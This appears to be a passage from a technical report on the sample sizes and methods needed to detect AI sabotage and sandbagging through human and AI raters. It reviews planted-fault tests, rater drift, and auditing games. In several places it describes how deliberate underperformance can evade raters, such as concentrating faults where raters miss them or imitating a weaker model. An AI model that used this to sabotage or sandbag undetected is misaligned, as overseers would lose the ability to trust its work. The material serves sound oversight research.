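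This shortcut works only if the overseer measures kappa on work with the same failure rate as the work it wants to monitor. If the raters in the running example label a test set in which half the episodes are failures, their agreement falls from 80% to 70% but kappa rises from 0.24 to 0.38, even though the raters have not changed. An overseer who relied on the higher kappa would underestimate the number of labels needed. Kappa is also misleading if raters tend to make the same mistakes, because shared errors raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

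In real data too, one pair of raters can agree more often than another but have a lower kappa. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), an expert and two trained raters used a three-level scale to judge how relevant engineering documents were to a search. One pair of raters agreed on 76.7% of 300 items and had a kappa of 0.51. Another pair agreed slightly more often, on 77.2% of 324 items, but had a kappa of 0.36.

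### More raters or more episodes

Several raters can label the same episode, with the majority deciding. If each of three raters independently flags an episode with probability s, at least two of them flag it with probability 3s² − 2s³. Majority voting therefore raises sensitivity from 70% to 78.4% and cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2.8%. J rises from 0.6 to about 0.76, and the overseer needs about 2,620 episodes instead of 5,890. But each episode now needs three labels, so the total is about 7,850 labels, a third more than with one rater.

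The company can avoid many of these labels by using the third rater only when the first two disagree. The first two agree on about 80% of episodes, and a third verdict could not change those results. This reduces the total to about 5,800 labels, slightly fewer than with one rater per episode.

Getting a second rating only for flagged episodes would take even less labelling. If an episode counts as failed only when a second rater also flags it, sensitivity drops to 49% and J to 0.48, but the false-alarm rate drops to 1%. The overseer then needs about 3,850 episodes and 4,500 labels. This assumes that the second rater judges independently, which may be hard to arrange if raters know that only flagged episodes get a second rating.

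| Labelling method | J | Episodes | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.60 | 5,890 | 5,890 |
| Second rater for flagged episodes only | 0.48 | 3,850 | 4,500 |
| Two raters, with a third to break ties | 0.76 | 2,620 | 5,800 |
| Three raters for every episode | 0.76 | 2,620 | 7,850 |
| Five raters for every episode | 0.83 | 1,970 | 9,850 |

Three full labels per episode make sense when episodes are scarce or expensive. Compared with one rater each, the method needs about 3,270 fewer episodes but about 1,960 more labels, so it is cheaper overall if producing an episode costs more than about 0.6 times as much as labelling it once. In the running example, the model completes 800 episodes a day that nobody labels, and labelling one of those is more useful than adding a second or third label to another episode. Three labels would be the better choice if the company urgently needed an answer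 and had plenty of raters. If raters labelled all 1,000 daily episodes, the test would take under three days with three labels on each, compared with nearly six days with one.

Adding independent raters cannot reduce the required number of episodes below the 1,470 needed with perfect labels, because the model's own failures vary by chance.

Experiments conflict on whether to spread a fixed number of ratings across more items or collect several ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. That fits the calculation here, where averaging two labels per episode would take about 24% more labels than using one. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion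 from simulations based on seven datasets. With the total number of ratings fixed, as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible than fewer ratings on more items.

The conflict may partly come from what the ratings are meant to measure. A bug fix either works or does not, and extra raters help to establish which. When the question is whether people find a remark offensive, there may be no single right answer, and the researcher also wants to know how opinions vary. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that, for such subjective labels, scoring a system against a panel's majority gives a biased estimate of its value to an individual user and can rank two systems in the wrong order. Comparing the system with one rater at a time avoids the bias. The case for majority voting in the running example therefore depends on raters trying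 to establish the same fact.

### Agreement among experts who grade AI work

Measured agreement among experts varies widely with the task. In *GDPval*, a test of AI models on professional work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare AI deliverables with human ones without telling them which was which. Three experts graded each sample on 220 tasks, and two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, with a tie counting as half an agreement. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so extra labels would be expensive. Agreement was lower for the more capable models, whose work was harder to distinguish from a professional's.

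Many such studies concern mental health, and the agreement they report ranges from good to very poor. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports earlier results in which clinicians used detailed criteria to judge the safety of simulated chatbot conversations. After training to a common standard, they reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts each rated 60 AI responses to people seeking emotional support. Kappa was 0.80 for how far a response soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem, and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. The 95% interval for the last figure ran from 0.04 to 0.64. If kappa is read as above, the number of labels needed could be anywhere from 1.6 to 25 times what perfect raters would need, so 60 responses are too few to plan how many labels to collect.

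Studies with graded marks often report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between the items. Random rater error doesn't change the average drop in marks caused by misbehaviour, but it increases the scatter, so the sample size needed with perfect marks must be divided by this correlation. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had 8 to 10 experts rate each transcript of simulated counselling by AI. The correlation for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales and 0.03 on the other. On the four better scales, a study using one expert's marks would therefore need four to five times as many transcripts as one with perfect marks. Averaging the marks of 8 to 10 independent experts would raise the correlation on those scales to between about 0.67 and 0.78.

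The largest set of judgements comes from HealthBench, a medical evaluation in which physicians decide whether a model's answer meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians judged the criterion met in 77.0% of verdicts and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

We can turn these figures into a sample size for the running example if we make some assumptions. Nearly all cases had two graders, so we treat 22.5% as the chance that two physicians disagree. We also assume that each case has a right answer, that all physicians have the same error rates, and that their errors are independent. Two physicians who each rejected 23% of answers at random would disagree 35.4% of the time, so kappa is about 0.36.

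Kappa alone does not determine J, because the true failure rate in HealthBench is unknown. If physicians are equally likely to be wrong about good and bad answers, their error rate e must satisfy 2e(1 − e) = 0.225, which gives an error rate of 12.9% and a J of 0.74. In the running example, raters with that error rate would flag 20.3% of the honest model's episodes and 21.8% of the degraded model's, so the overseer would need about 4,630 labels. Other splits between missed failures and false alarms would fit the same data, and the number of labels needed could be anywhere between about 3,050 and 5,600. One such split is a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, nearly the same as in the running example. The example's invented raters are therefore plausible, although physicians judging medical answers may not be a good guide to programmers judging bug fixes.

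Choosing different physicians would barely have reduced the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers, and disagreed on borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving raters more information might therefore raise J, but probably only slightly, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

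Differences between raters still matter when a few people do all the labelling. In HealthBench, the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 points in how often physicians accept an answer. If the overseer's raters varied as much, the average flagged share would vary by about 2.1 points between teams of ten, more than the 1.2-point gap the overseer is looking for. More labels from the same ten people would not reduce this variation. The overseer can remove most of it by having the same team also label the honest model's work, mixed in with the rest.

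*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that significance was harder to reach in simulations that modelled how each rater behaved across items. The best number of raters per item also rose, from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

Evidence on actual bug fixes is scarcer. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source software review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68%. If all 47 fixes were good, the false-alarm rate was about 32% (95% interval 20% to 46%). Even if such reviewers caught every failed fix, the overseer would need nearly 8,000 labels to detect the 2-point drop. That figure is probably too high for a company that only wants to know whether a fix works, because the maintainers also rejected fixes for poor style, they could not run the projects' usual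 automated checks, and standards may have changed since the original decisions. Each fix had only one reviewer, so the study can't show how often reviewers agree.

Some disagreement between raters looks systematic. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems, and the intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.27. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. Where one expert gave high marks, the others consistently gave low ones. The researchers traced this pattern to different clinical approaches. A majority vote among such raters would depend on which experts the company hired.

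## Faults that raters consistently miss

The calculations for random label errors assumed that raters had a 70% chance of flagging any failed episode, whatever caused the failure. Raters may miss sabotaged episodes more often than ordinary failures. If so, a drop caused by sabotage changes the labels much less, and in the worst case not at all.

### When raters catch sabotage less often than ordinary failures

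Suppose that in every 100 episodes the degraded model makes 10 ordinary mistakes, the same number as an honest model, and sabotages 2 episodes that would otherwise have been good. Raters flag 70% of the ordinary failures and 10% of the good episodes, as before, but only 20% of the sabotaged ones. On average, they flag 7 ordinary failures, 8.8 good episodes and 0.4 sabotaged ones, a total of 16.2, compared with 16 for the honest model. The 2-point drop in performance now raises the flagged share by 0.2 points, a sixth of the earlier 1.2 points.

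In general, the flagged share rises by

(s − f)δ

where s is the share of sabotaged episodes that raters flag and f is the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity to ordinary failures does not appear, because both models make the same ordinary mistakes. With flagged shares of 16.0% and 16.2%, the sample-size formula gives about 208,500 labels. At 200 a day, the company would need nearly three years to collect them.

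| Share of sabotaged episodes flagged | Rise in flagged share | Labels needed | Time at 200 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 points | 5,890 | 29 days |
| 50% | 0.8 points | 13,200 | 66 days |
| 30% | 0.4 points | 52,300 | 9 months |
| 20% | 0.2 points | 208,500 | 2.9 years |
| 15% | 0.1 points | 832,000 | 11 years |
| 10% | none | no number is enough | – |

In the last row, raters flag sabotaged episodes as often as good ones, so replacing one with the other does not change the labels. Raters might even flag sabotaged work less often than honest work. If they flagged only 5% of it, the flagged share would fall to 15.9%, and the degraded model would look slightly better than the honest one.

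The usual error bars do not reflect this. Suppose that after a year the overseer has 73,000 labels, of which 16.2% are flags, and corrects for rater error using the 70% sensitivity measured on ordinary failures. The estimated failure rate is 10.3%, with a 95% interval of 9.9% to 10.8% if the raters' error rates are treated as known exactly, but the true rate is 12%. Another year of labels would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

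### Errors that raters share

Majority voting increases the number of episodes needed to detect faults that most raters miss, although it more than halved that number when raters caught 70% of failures. If three independent raters each flag 20% of sabotaged episodes, a majority flags only 10.4% of them. The false-alarm rate also falls, from 10% to 2.8%, but the gap between the two rates shrinks from 10 points to 7.6. The overseer would need about 250,000 episodes with three labels each, instead of 208,500 with one.

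Counting an episode as suspect when any of the three raters flags it works better here. The overseer would then need about 74,000 episodes, or 222,000 labels. But this depends on the raters missing different episodes, and it can fail when there is shared rater error, a mistake that most raters make on the same kind of episode. Suppose every rater can see the fault in one sabotaged episode out of five, and no rater can see the faults in the other four. Each rater's sensitivity is still 20%, but three raters catch no more sabotage than one.

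Shared errors also raise agreement. Two such raters would agree about every sabotaged episode, compared with 68% of them if each missed 80% independently.

Much of the recent work measuring shared error studies AI raters, because researchers can easily give many models the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the sentences in a pair relate. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The design effect for repeated attempts at one task also applies to multiple judges, and it reduces the nine votes to the equivalent of 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

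By the same measure, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. These figures probably overstate how independent people's errors are. Kohli treated the majority verdict of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people make would not have counted as an error. The figures also come from pooled labels, so they can't show whether particular annotators tend to make mistakes on the same items.

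More accurate raters can have more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

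The errors of frontier and open-weight judges were only weakly correlated (about 0.07), so an overseer could gain information by combining strong and weak raters. But greater independence did not always improve the verdicts. On one dataset, a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes before choosing a voting rule. Neither their experiments nor Kohli's involved deliberate faults.

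### Whether deliberate faults gather where raters are weak

An honest model and its raters each make mistakes on work they find hard. Those mistakes may overlap, but an honest model has no reason to favour the ones that raters miss. A model trying to do worse without detection would have a reason, and might favour them if it could predict what raters overlook. Raters would then be much less likely to flag its sabotage than its ordinary failures. An overseer has to test this assumption, because both parts of it can fail.

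Training a model on human approval can also concentrate ordinary mistakes where raters are weak, because it rewards errors that people fail to notice as well as correct work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. On a question-answering task, human evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after it. With a more general training reward, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. Models trained on a reward without the same imperfections misled people far less often when they were wrong.

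Low sensitivity is therefore not a sign of intent. An overseer also cannot assume that a sensitivity of 70% measured on last year's model still holds after further training on the same raters' verdicts.

The other part of the assumption fails if a model predicts its reviewers badly. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) included a game in which one model tried to get several consequential bugs past a second model that reviewed its code. The first model won only if the bugs stayed in place for two simulated weeks without arousing suspicion. It won about 10% of games against Claude 3 Opus as reviewer and about 1% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. Both models are now old, and the game required more than quiet sabotage does, because a quiet saboteur can let a reviewer find some of its faults as long as each one passes for an ordinary mistake.

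### Drift in rating standards

Raters may also change how strict they are while the model stays the same. In the running example, the result can change if raters judge only about one good episode in 75 differently. If the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 11.3%, an honest model looks degraded. If it instead falls to about 8.6%, the degraded model's flagged share returns to 16% and the signal disappears.

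Human standards can move by much more than this within one exam. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports that examiners in practical tests for medical students scored the same recorded performances 6.2% lower late in the sequence than early in it. The study describes this effect as small, at 0.35 standard deviations, but the signal in the running example is about a tenth of that size, at 0.03 standard deviations of a single verdict. Earlier research found that scores sometimes rise over an exam and sometimes fall, so the overseer can't simply correct for fatigue.

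How often raters see a failure can also change how readily they report it, which researchers call the prevalence effect. People who search for rare targets usually become more reluctant to report one, but *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites research that found the opposite. The effect seems to depend on feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that rarity made participants more reluctant when they learned after each image whether they had been right. Without feedback, the effect was absent or slightly reversed. The reluctance also carried over into the next block of images, so a change in the mix of tasks could affect raters' labels for some time afterwards.

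Developers replace AI raters with new versions, which can score the same work differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals with the same instructions. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about 0.33 standard deviations, so newer judges are not always stricter. Gemma's new version seemed stricter on a specially constructed set of proposals, but on a broader set the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral's new version gave the same score to 93% of proposals, although its written comments differed from proposal to proposal.

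Rater drift is easier to separate from degradation in the monitored system when raters regularly re-score the same items. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, which the current AI judge regularly re-scores alongside its normal work. The monitored system cannot affect the anchors, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. In tests where the judge's version changed, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge's scoring prompt became stricter, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another.

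If the anchor alarm and the main alarm go off close together, Li's rule attributes both to the judge. That is sensible when the judge's scores have become unreliable, but nobody would notice a real drop that happened at the same time until someone checked again.

The number of anchor ratings needed depends on the smallest drift that matters. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 11.3% takes about 3,250 ratings of episodes known to be good, which would use the company's entire labelling budget for more than two weeks. With 200 ratings, the false-alarm rate would have to rise by 5.7 points before the overseer could reliably detect the change. Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls when a new judge arrives. That is ample for detecting shifts of 0.3 standard deviations but not for one of 0.04, which would look the same as the model's degradation. Comparing each anchor's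 new verdict with its old one reduces the number needed if the judge is consistent. Human raters may remember items they have seen before, so checking them would require a larger stock of anchors.

### Measured detection of deliberate faults

In 2024, Anthropic also tested whether an AI model could steer people towards bad decisions. Participants made fictional business decisions that involved too much information to absorb without an AI assistant. Some of the assistants tried to lead them to the wrong choice, some more aggressively than others, and the rest did not. People with the most aggressive assistant made the correct decision less often and were more suspicious of their assistant. The subtler assistants had no statistically significant effect.

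That result does not show that subtle sabotage is harmless. Anthropic called the experiment small-scale, and its summary gives neither the number of participants nor a confidence interval. Suppose each group had 100 people and 80% of both groups decided correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −11 to +11 percentage points, so a subtle assistant could still have reduced correct decisions by 10 points. Reliably detecting a 2-point fall from 80% would take about 5,100 people in each group. Some participants also accepted the assistant's advice uncritically, so the bad decisions may have reflected their inattention more than the model's skill.

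More recent evidence comes from a 2026 experiment on machine-learning research code. The researchers took nine existing codebases and made an honest version of each, which reproduced a published finding, and one or two sabotaged versions, which changed the finding. Auditors received a version with a 50% chance of being sabotaged, estimated the probability of sabotage, and proposed up to five fixes. The human auditors had two hours and help from AI models.

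The best auditor was a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given a random pair of one honest and one sabotaged version, it would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 77% of the time, against 68% for people and 50% for guessing. The model's first proposed fix was correct for 42% of the sabotaged versions, compared with 38% for people.

These figures are imprecise because they come from nine honest versions and at most 18 sabotaged ones. If we treat each version as one independent case, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 95% for the model and from about 47% to 89% for people. The experiment is therefore evidence that the best model did better than guessing, but it doesn't rule out that people were guessing or show which of the two is better. The interval for the model's 42% success rate at fixing sabotage, even at its narrowest, runs from about 19% to 65%. Auditing the same nine codebases again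 would not narrow these intervals much, because the faults would be the same.

The average also hides large differences between faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro's five guesses included the right fix for nearly all the sabotages that were formal errors in code or mathematics. For four other sabotages, no type of auditor found the right fix more than 20% of the time. Auditors also had difficulty with honest versions, because real research code contains bugs and odd choices that look suspicious. Most auditors put the chance of sabotage above 50% for most versions, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 usually put it below 50%, even when it had proposed the right fix.

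In the running example, the best model's 77% corresponds roughly to a label discrimination of about 0.4, if suspicion scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and the overseer uses the best threshold. Such an auditor might, for example, flag 70% of sabotaged work and 30% of honest work. An overseer using it to detect sabotage that occurs in 2% of episodes would need about 20,400 audits. This assumes that small bug fixes are as easy to audit as whole research projects, which nobody has established.

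Another approach is to audit the model as a whole. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-deployment audit on models that they had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. With so few models, these results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs were also not trained to hide their sabotage, so the result has little bearing on quiet sabotage.

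### Planted-fault tests

An overseer can measure its own raters by planting faults. Someone prepares episodes with known faults, mixes them into the normal work, and counts how many the raters flag. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the approximate number of planted faults is

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / m²

which is about 323 for a sensitivity of 70% and a margin of 5 points. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper about tests for tuberculosis in cattle, point out that this formula always gives too low a number. It ignores the chance that the observed sensitivity differs from the true one. Their exact method requires 353 for the same precision, with an 80% chance of achieving it.

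Far fewer planted faults can reveal a serious weakness. Raters with a true sensitivity of 70% will flag four or fewer of ten planted faults less than 5% of the time, while raters with a sensitivity of 20% will do so 97% of the time. It takes about 70 planted faults to show that raters flag 20% of them rather than the 10% they would flag in good work. The overseer can test the assumption about deliberate faults by planting some that imitate ordinary mistakes and others that imitate sabotage. About a dozen of each would usually be enough to detect a difference between 70% sensitivity to one kind and 20% to the other, but detecting a difference between 70% and 60% takes about 280 of each.

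When sensitivity is low, even a precise estimate of it leaves the required sample size very uncertain. With around 250 planted faults, the overseer could estimate a sensitivity of 20% to within 5 points. Detecting the 2-point drop would then take about 93,000 labels if the true sensitivity is 25%, and about 832,000 if it is 15%.

Planted faults can also change the raters' behaviour. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes slipping breast-cancer cases into the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Radiologists missed more of these cancers than they did in a laboratory test where cancer was common. A test with many faults can therefore overstate the share of faults that the same raters would catch in their daily work.

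Planting more faults does not necessarily make raters better. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants in a simulated screening task found more targets when researchers added fake ones, but in one experiment their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. In the running example, planting four faults a day would raise the share of failures among the items raters see from 10% to about 12%, and the test would take 81 days. Planting twenty a day would shorten the test to a little over two weeks but raise the share to about 18%. Failures are much more common here than cancer is in screening, so the effect on raters may be smaller.

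The overseer also has to decide how many different faults to plant. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to peer reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors, or about 30%. With so many reviewers, each paper's average is precise to within about 2 percentage points for those nine errors, but a different nine might have given a very different average.

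An average sensitivity can therefore be misleading about sabotage. If raters catch every planted fault of one kind and 40% of another, and the test contains equal numbers of both, the measured sensitivity is 70%. But if a model produced only the second kind, raters would catch 40% of its faults. Reporting each kind separately avoids this problem but requires more planted faults. With 323 faults divided among ten kinds, the margin of error for each kind is about 16 points, and restoring the 5-point margin would take about 3,230 faults. A planted-fault test also measures sensitivity to the faults its designers thought of, and a model may produce others. Rydevik and colleagues note a similar limit in medicine, where animals infected on purpose may not respond to a test as naturally infected ones do.

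## Choosing a baseline and telling sabotage from lack of skill

The overseer can use planted faults to measure how good its raters are. It also needs to know how often an honest model of the same ability would fail, a rate we have so far assumed to be 10%. Nobody can observe that honest model directly, so the overseer has to compare the monitored model with something else.

### Four baselines

The main candidates for a baseline are an earlier version of the model, another model the overseer trusts, human workers, and the same model on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose the monitored model fails 12% of episodes and would fail 10% if it were honest. The true degradation is 2 percentage points, but comparing the model with any of the hypothetical baselines below would give the wrong estimate.

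| Baseline | Its failure rate | How the monitored model appears |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, less able version | 12% | Unchanged |
| Weaker trusted model | 20% | 8 points better |
| Human workers | 15% | 3 points better |
| Same model on easier, checkable tasks | 7% | 5 points worse |

An earlier version of the model is a good baseline for detecting a sudden change. If the tasks, the raters and the model's ability have stayed the same, a higher failure rate after an update means the update made the work worse. But a new model is often more capable than the one it replaces, so it would fail less often if it were honest. In the table, sabotage cancels out the improvement the company would otherwise have seen.

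Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. Suppose ten monthly updates each raise the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, and the overseer has 6,000 correct labels for each version. Comparing two neighbouring versions would raise an alarm about 10% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. Comparing the tenth update with the original model would detect the decline about 97% of the time. The company should therefore keep the original model so that it can run it and the latest version on today's tasks.

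Models that an overseer can trust tend to be weaker than the model it wants to check. A weaker model's performance gives only a rough lower limit on what to expect from the stronger one, and even that limit can be wrong. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a small model won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent, more than some much larger models did. An overseer using the small model as a baseline might have suspected the larger ones of losing on purpose.

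Comparing an AI system with human workers shows whether it is worth using. A model that fails 12% of bug fixes does better than people who fail 15%, but it may still be sabotaging 2% of the fixes. Raters may also judge human and AI work by different standards, and a human baseline depends heavily on who rates the work, as METR's study of software maintainers showed.

Checkable tasks let the overseer measure performance without relying on raters. If the model does much worse on work that nobody can check, it may be holding back, or that work may be harder. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by keeping the task the same and changing the circumstances. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had models act as research assistants inside an AI company. AISI varied whether the work served safety research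 or general aims such as better mathematics, and kept the research activities and a threat to replace the model the same.

*Propensities Please* (2026) tests a model on the same data-analysis question in two conditions. In one, the model sees only the question. In the other, it also sees a note saying that it has already answered ten questions correctly and that developers will remove its ability to sabotage if it answers any more. A model that does worse after reading the note has a capability it is not showing. But this comparison would not detect a model that holds back equally in both conditions.

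### Degradation from the first day

Suppose the model in the running example has failed 12% of episodes since the company first deployed it. After a year of perfect labels, the overseer knows the failure rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. But the rate has never changed, so a test that compares the second half of the year with the first will raise an alarm 5% of the time, as it would for an honest model. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the power of the test equals its significance level at any sample size.

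The overseer needs a reference point from outside the model's own record. For multiple-choice tests, this could be the score expected from guessing. Doctors use this score to detect patients who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score near chance, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models, using ten-option questions, where guessing gives 10%. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects, and the lowest score was 15.6%. One model mostly picked options in the middle of the list, and its accuracy rose by almost 33 points on physics questions where the correct answer was option E. Two models scored far below chance, in one case 2.4%, but only when told to pick the least likely answer.

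A low score of that kind would be strong evidence of sabotage, but the lack of one is little evidence against it. The method also has no obvious use for bug-fixing tasks, where there is no natural score for guessing and a quiet saboteur still gets 88% right.

### A test built on two models of behaviour

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, asked whether scores alone could distinguish sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from lack of skill. In their simulation, an agent takes a 50-round test for dangerous abilities. In each round it chooses one of five actions, with average danger scores from 2.4 to 78.4. The agent prefers high scores, but if its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise they release it to act without supervision for a further period, so a rational agent holds back during the test.

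The null hypothesis is that the agent is sandbagging and follows the best possible strategy for this situation. The alternative is that it lacks skill, which Dyer and colleagues represent as always taking the weakest action. For a sequence of scores r, they calculate the likelihood ratio

Λ = f₁(r) / f₀(r)

where f₁ is the probability of those scores if the agent lacks skill and f₀ is their probability if it is sandbagging. If Λ is above a chosen cut-off, the test concludes that the agent lacks skill. The significance level here is the chance of clearing a sandbagger, whereas in the running example it is the chance of a false alarm about an honest model.

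A single score can be enough to tell sandbagging from lack of skill. The top score of 90 follows the strongest action 75% of the time and the weakest action 1% of the time. In a round where a sandbagger would take the strongest action, a score of 90 multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 75.

Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs under each hypothesis. With a limit of 500 points, the test separated the hypotheses almost perfectly, however long the unsupervised period. An agent with a lenient limit can get some high scores before it has to hold back, and these reveal its skill. With a limit of 200, the test became less reliable as the unsupervised period grew. With the strictest limit, 100, it became almost useless once that period was long enough, though the paper is inconsistent about whether 100 rounds is long enough.

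The test fails under the strict limit because a single score of 90 nearly uses up the limit, so the sandbagger has to rely heavily on the weakest action, as an unskilled agent would. When both hypotheses predict the same action in a round, every score is equally likely under both and the ratio does not change. A limit of 100 is also a poor safety test because an agent that always took the weakest action would reach it in more than half of its runs.

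By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same significance level has more power, but this holds only if both descriptions of behaviour are correct. An overseer doesn't know exactly how a real model would hold back, and an unskilled model would not always do the worst thing available. Dyer and colleagues add that an agent that knew about the test might hold back in a way the test wasn't designed for.

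The labels in the running example cannot distinguish sabotage from lack of skill, because either could produce the same 12% failure rate. If raters flag sabotaged episodes as often as ordinary failures, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations stays at 1 whether the overseer collects 200 labels or 73,000. To tell them apart, the overseer needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as the pattern of tasks the model fails or its response to further training.

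### The sandbagging auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, looked for such evidence in real language models. A red team prepared five models for a blue team to examine. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could confirm that these models had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

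The blue team first spent 160 person-hours on methods that did not train the models, and classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, Oak, but put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models. It recommended the other sandbagger, Cedar, as the only model fit to deploy. With training allowed for another 80 person-hours, it classified two of the five correctly. It caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but it also cleared Oak and still accused the other two benign models.

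Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time, so these scores don't show that the blue team did worse than guessing. Three benign models are also too few to establish a false-positive rate. The blue team may have overstated its confidence because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

| Method | Sandbagging models | Benign models |
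|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Little gain for Cedar, 8 points for Oak on hacking | Often similar or larger gains |
| Deception probes | Clear signal for Cedar, no usable signal for Oak | False alarms caused by double negatives |
| Training on one correct example from the same test | Full performance restored | Gains of 10 points in some cases |
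| Training on an example from another test | Large gains for Cedar, almost none for Oak | Some gains |

Cedar escaped notice because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, including the probabilities the weaker model gave to each possible next word. Its mistakes therefore looked unintentional. In a practice game, by contrast, a model trained from instructions to underperform sometimes made obviously intentional errors.

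One of the benign models, Yew, was a copy of the trusted model the blue team used as its baseline, padded with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team wrongly expected a model of that apparent size to do better and put the chance of sandbagging at 95%, even though its baseline was a perfect match.

Deception probes are simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. They correctly pointed to Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) later gave some support for that caution, citing findings that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

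Training on one correct example was the most effective method. It would also have exposed Oak, which gained about 35 points on hacking challenges when the researchers tried it after the game. But one benign model gained 10 points on science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The rules required a sandbagger to hold back at least that much on some test. A 2-point degradation would be indistinguishable from gains this large in models that weren't sandbagging.

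### Adding noise to a model's weights

A way to detect underperformance without an honest baseline would solve much of the overseer's problem. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) claimed to have one in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and retested it at many noise levels. Noise should make an honest model perform worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever is holding the model back before it damages the underlying ability.

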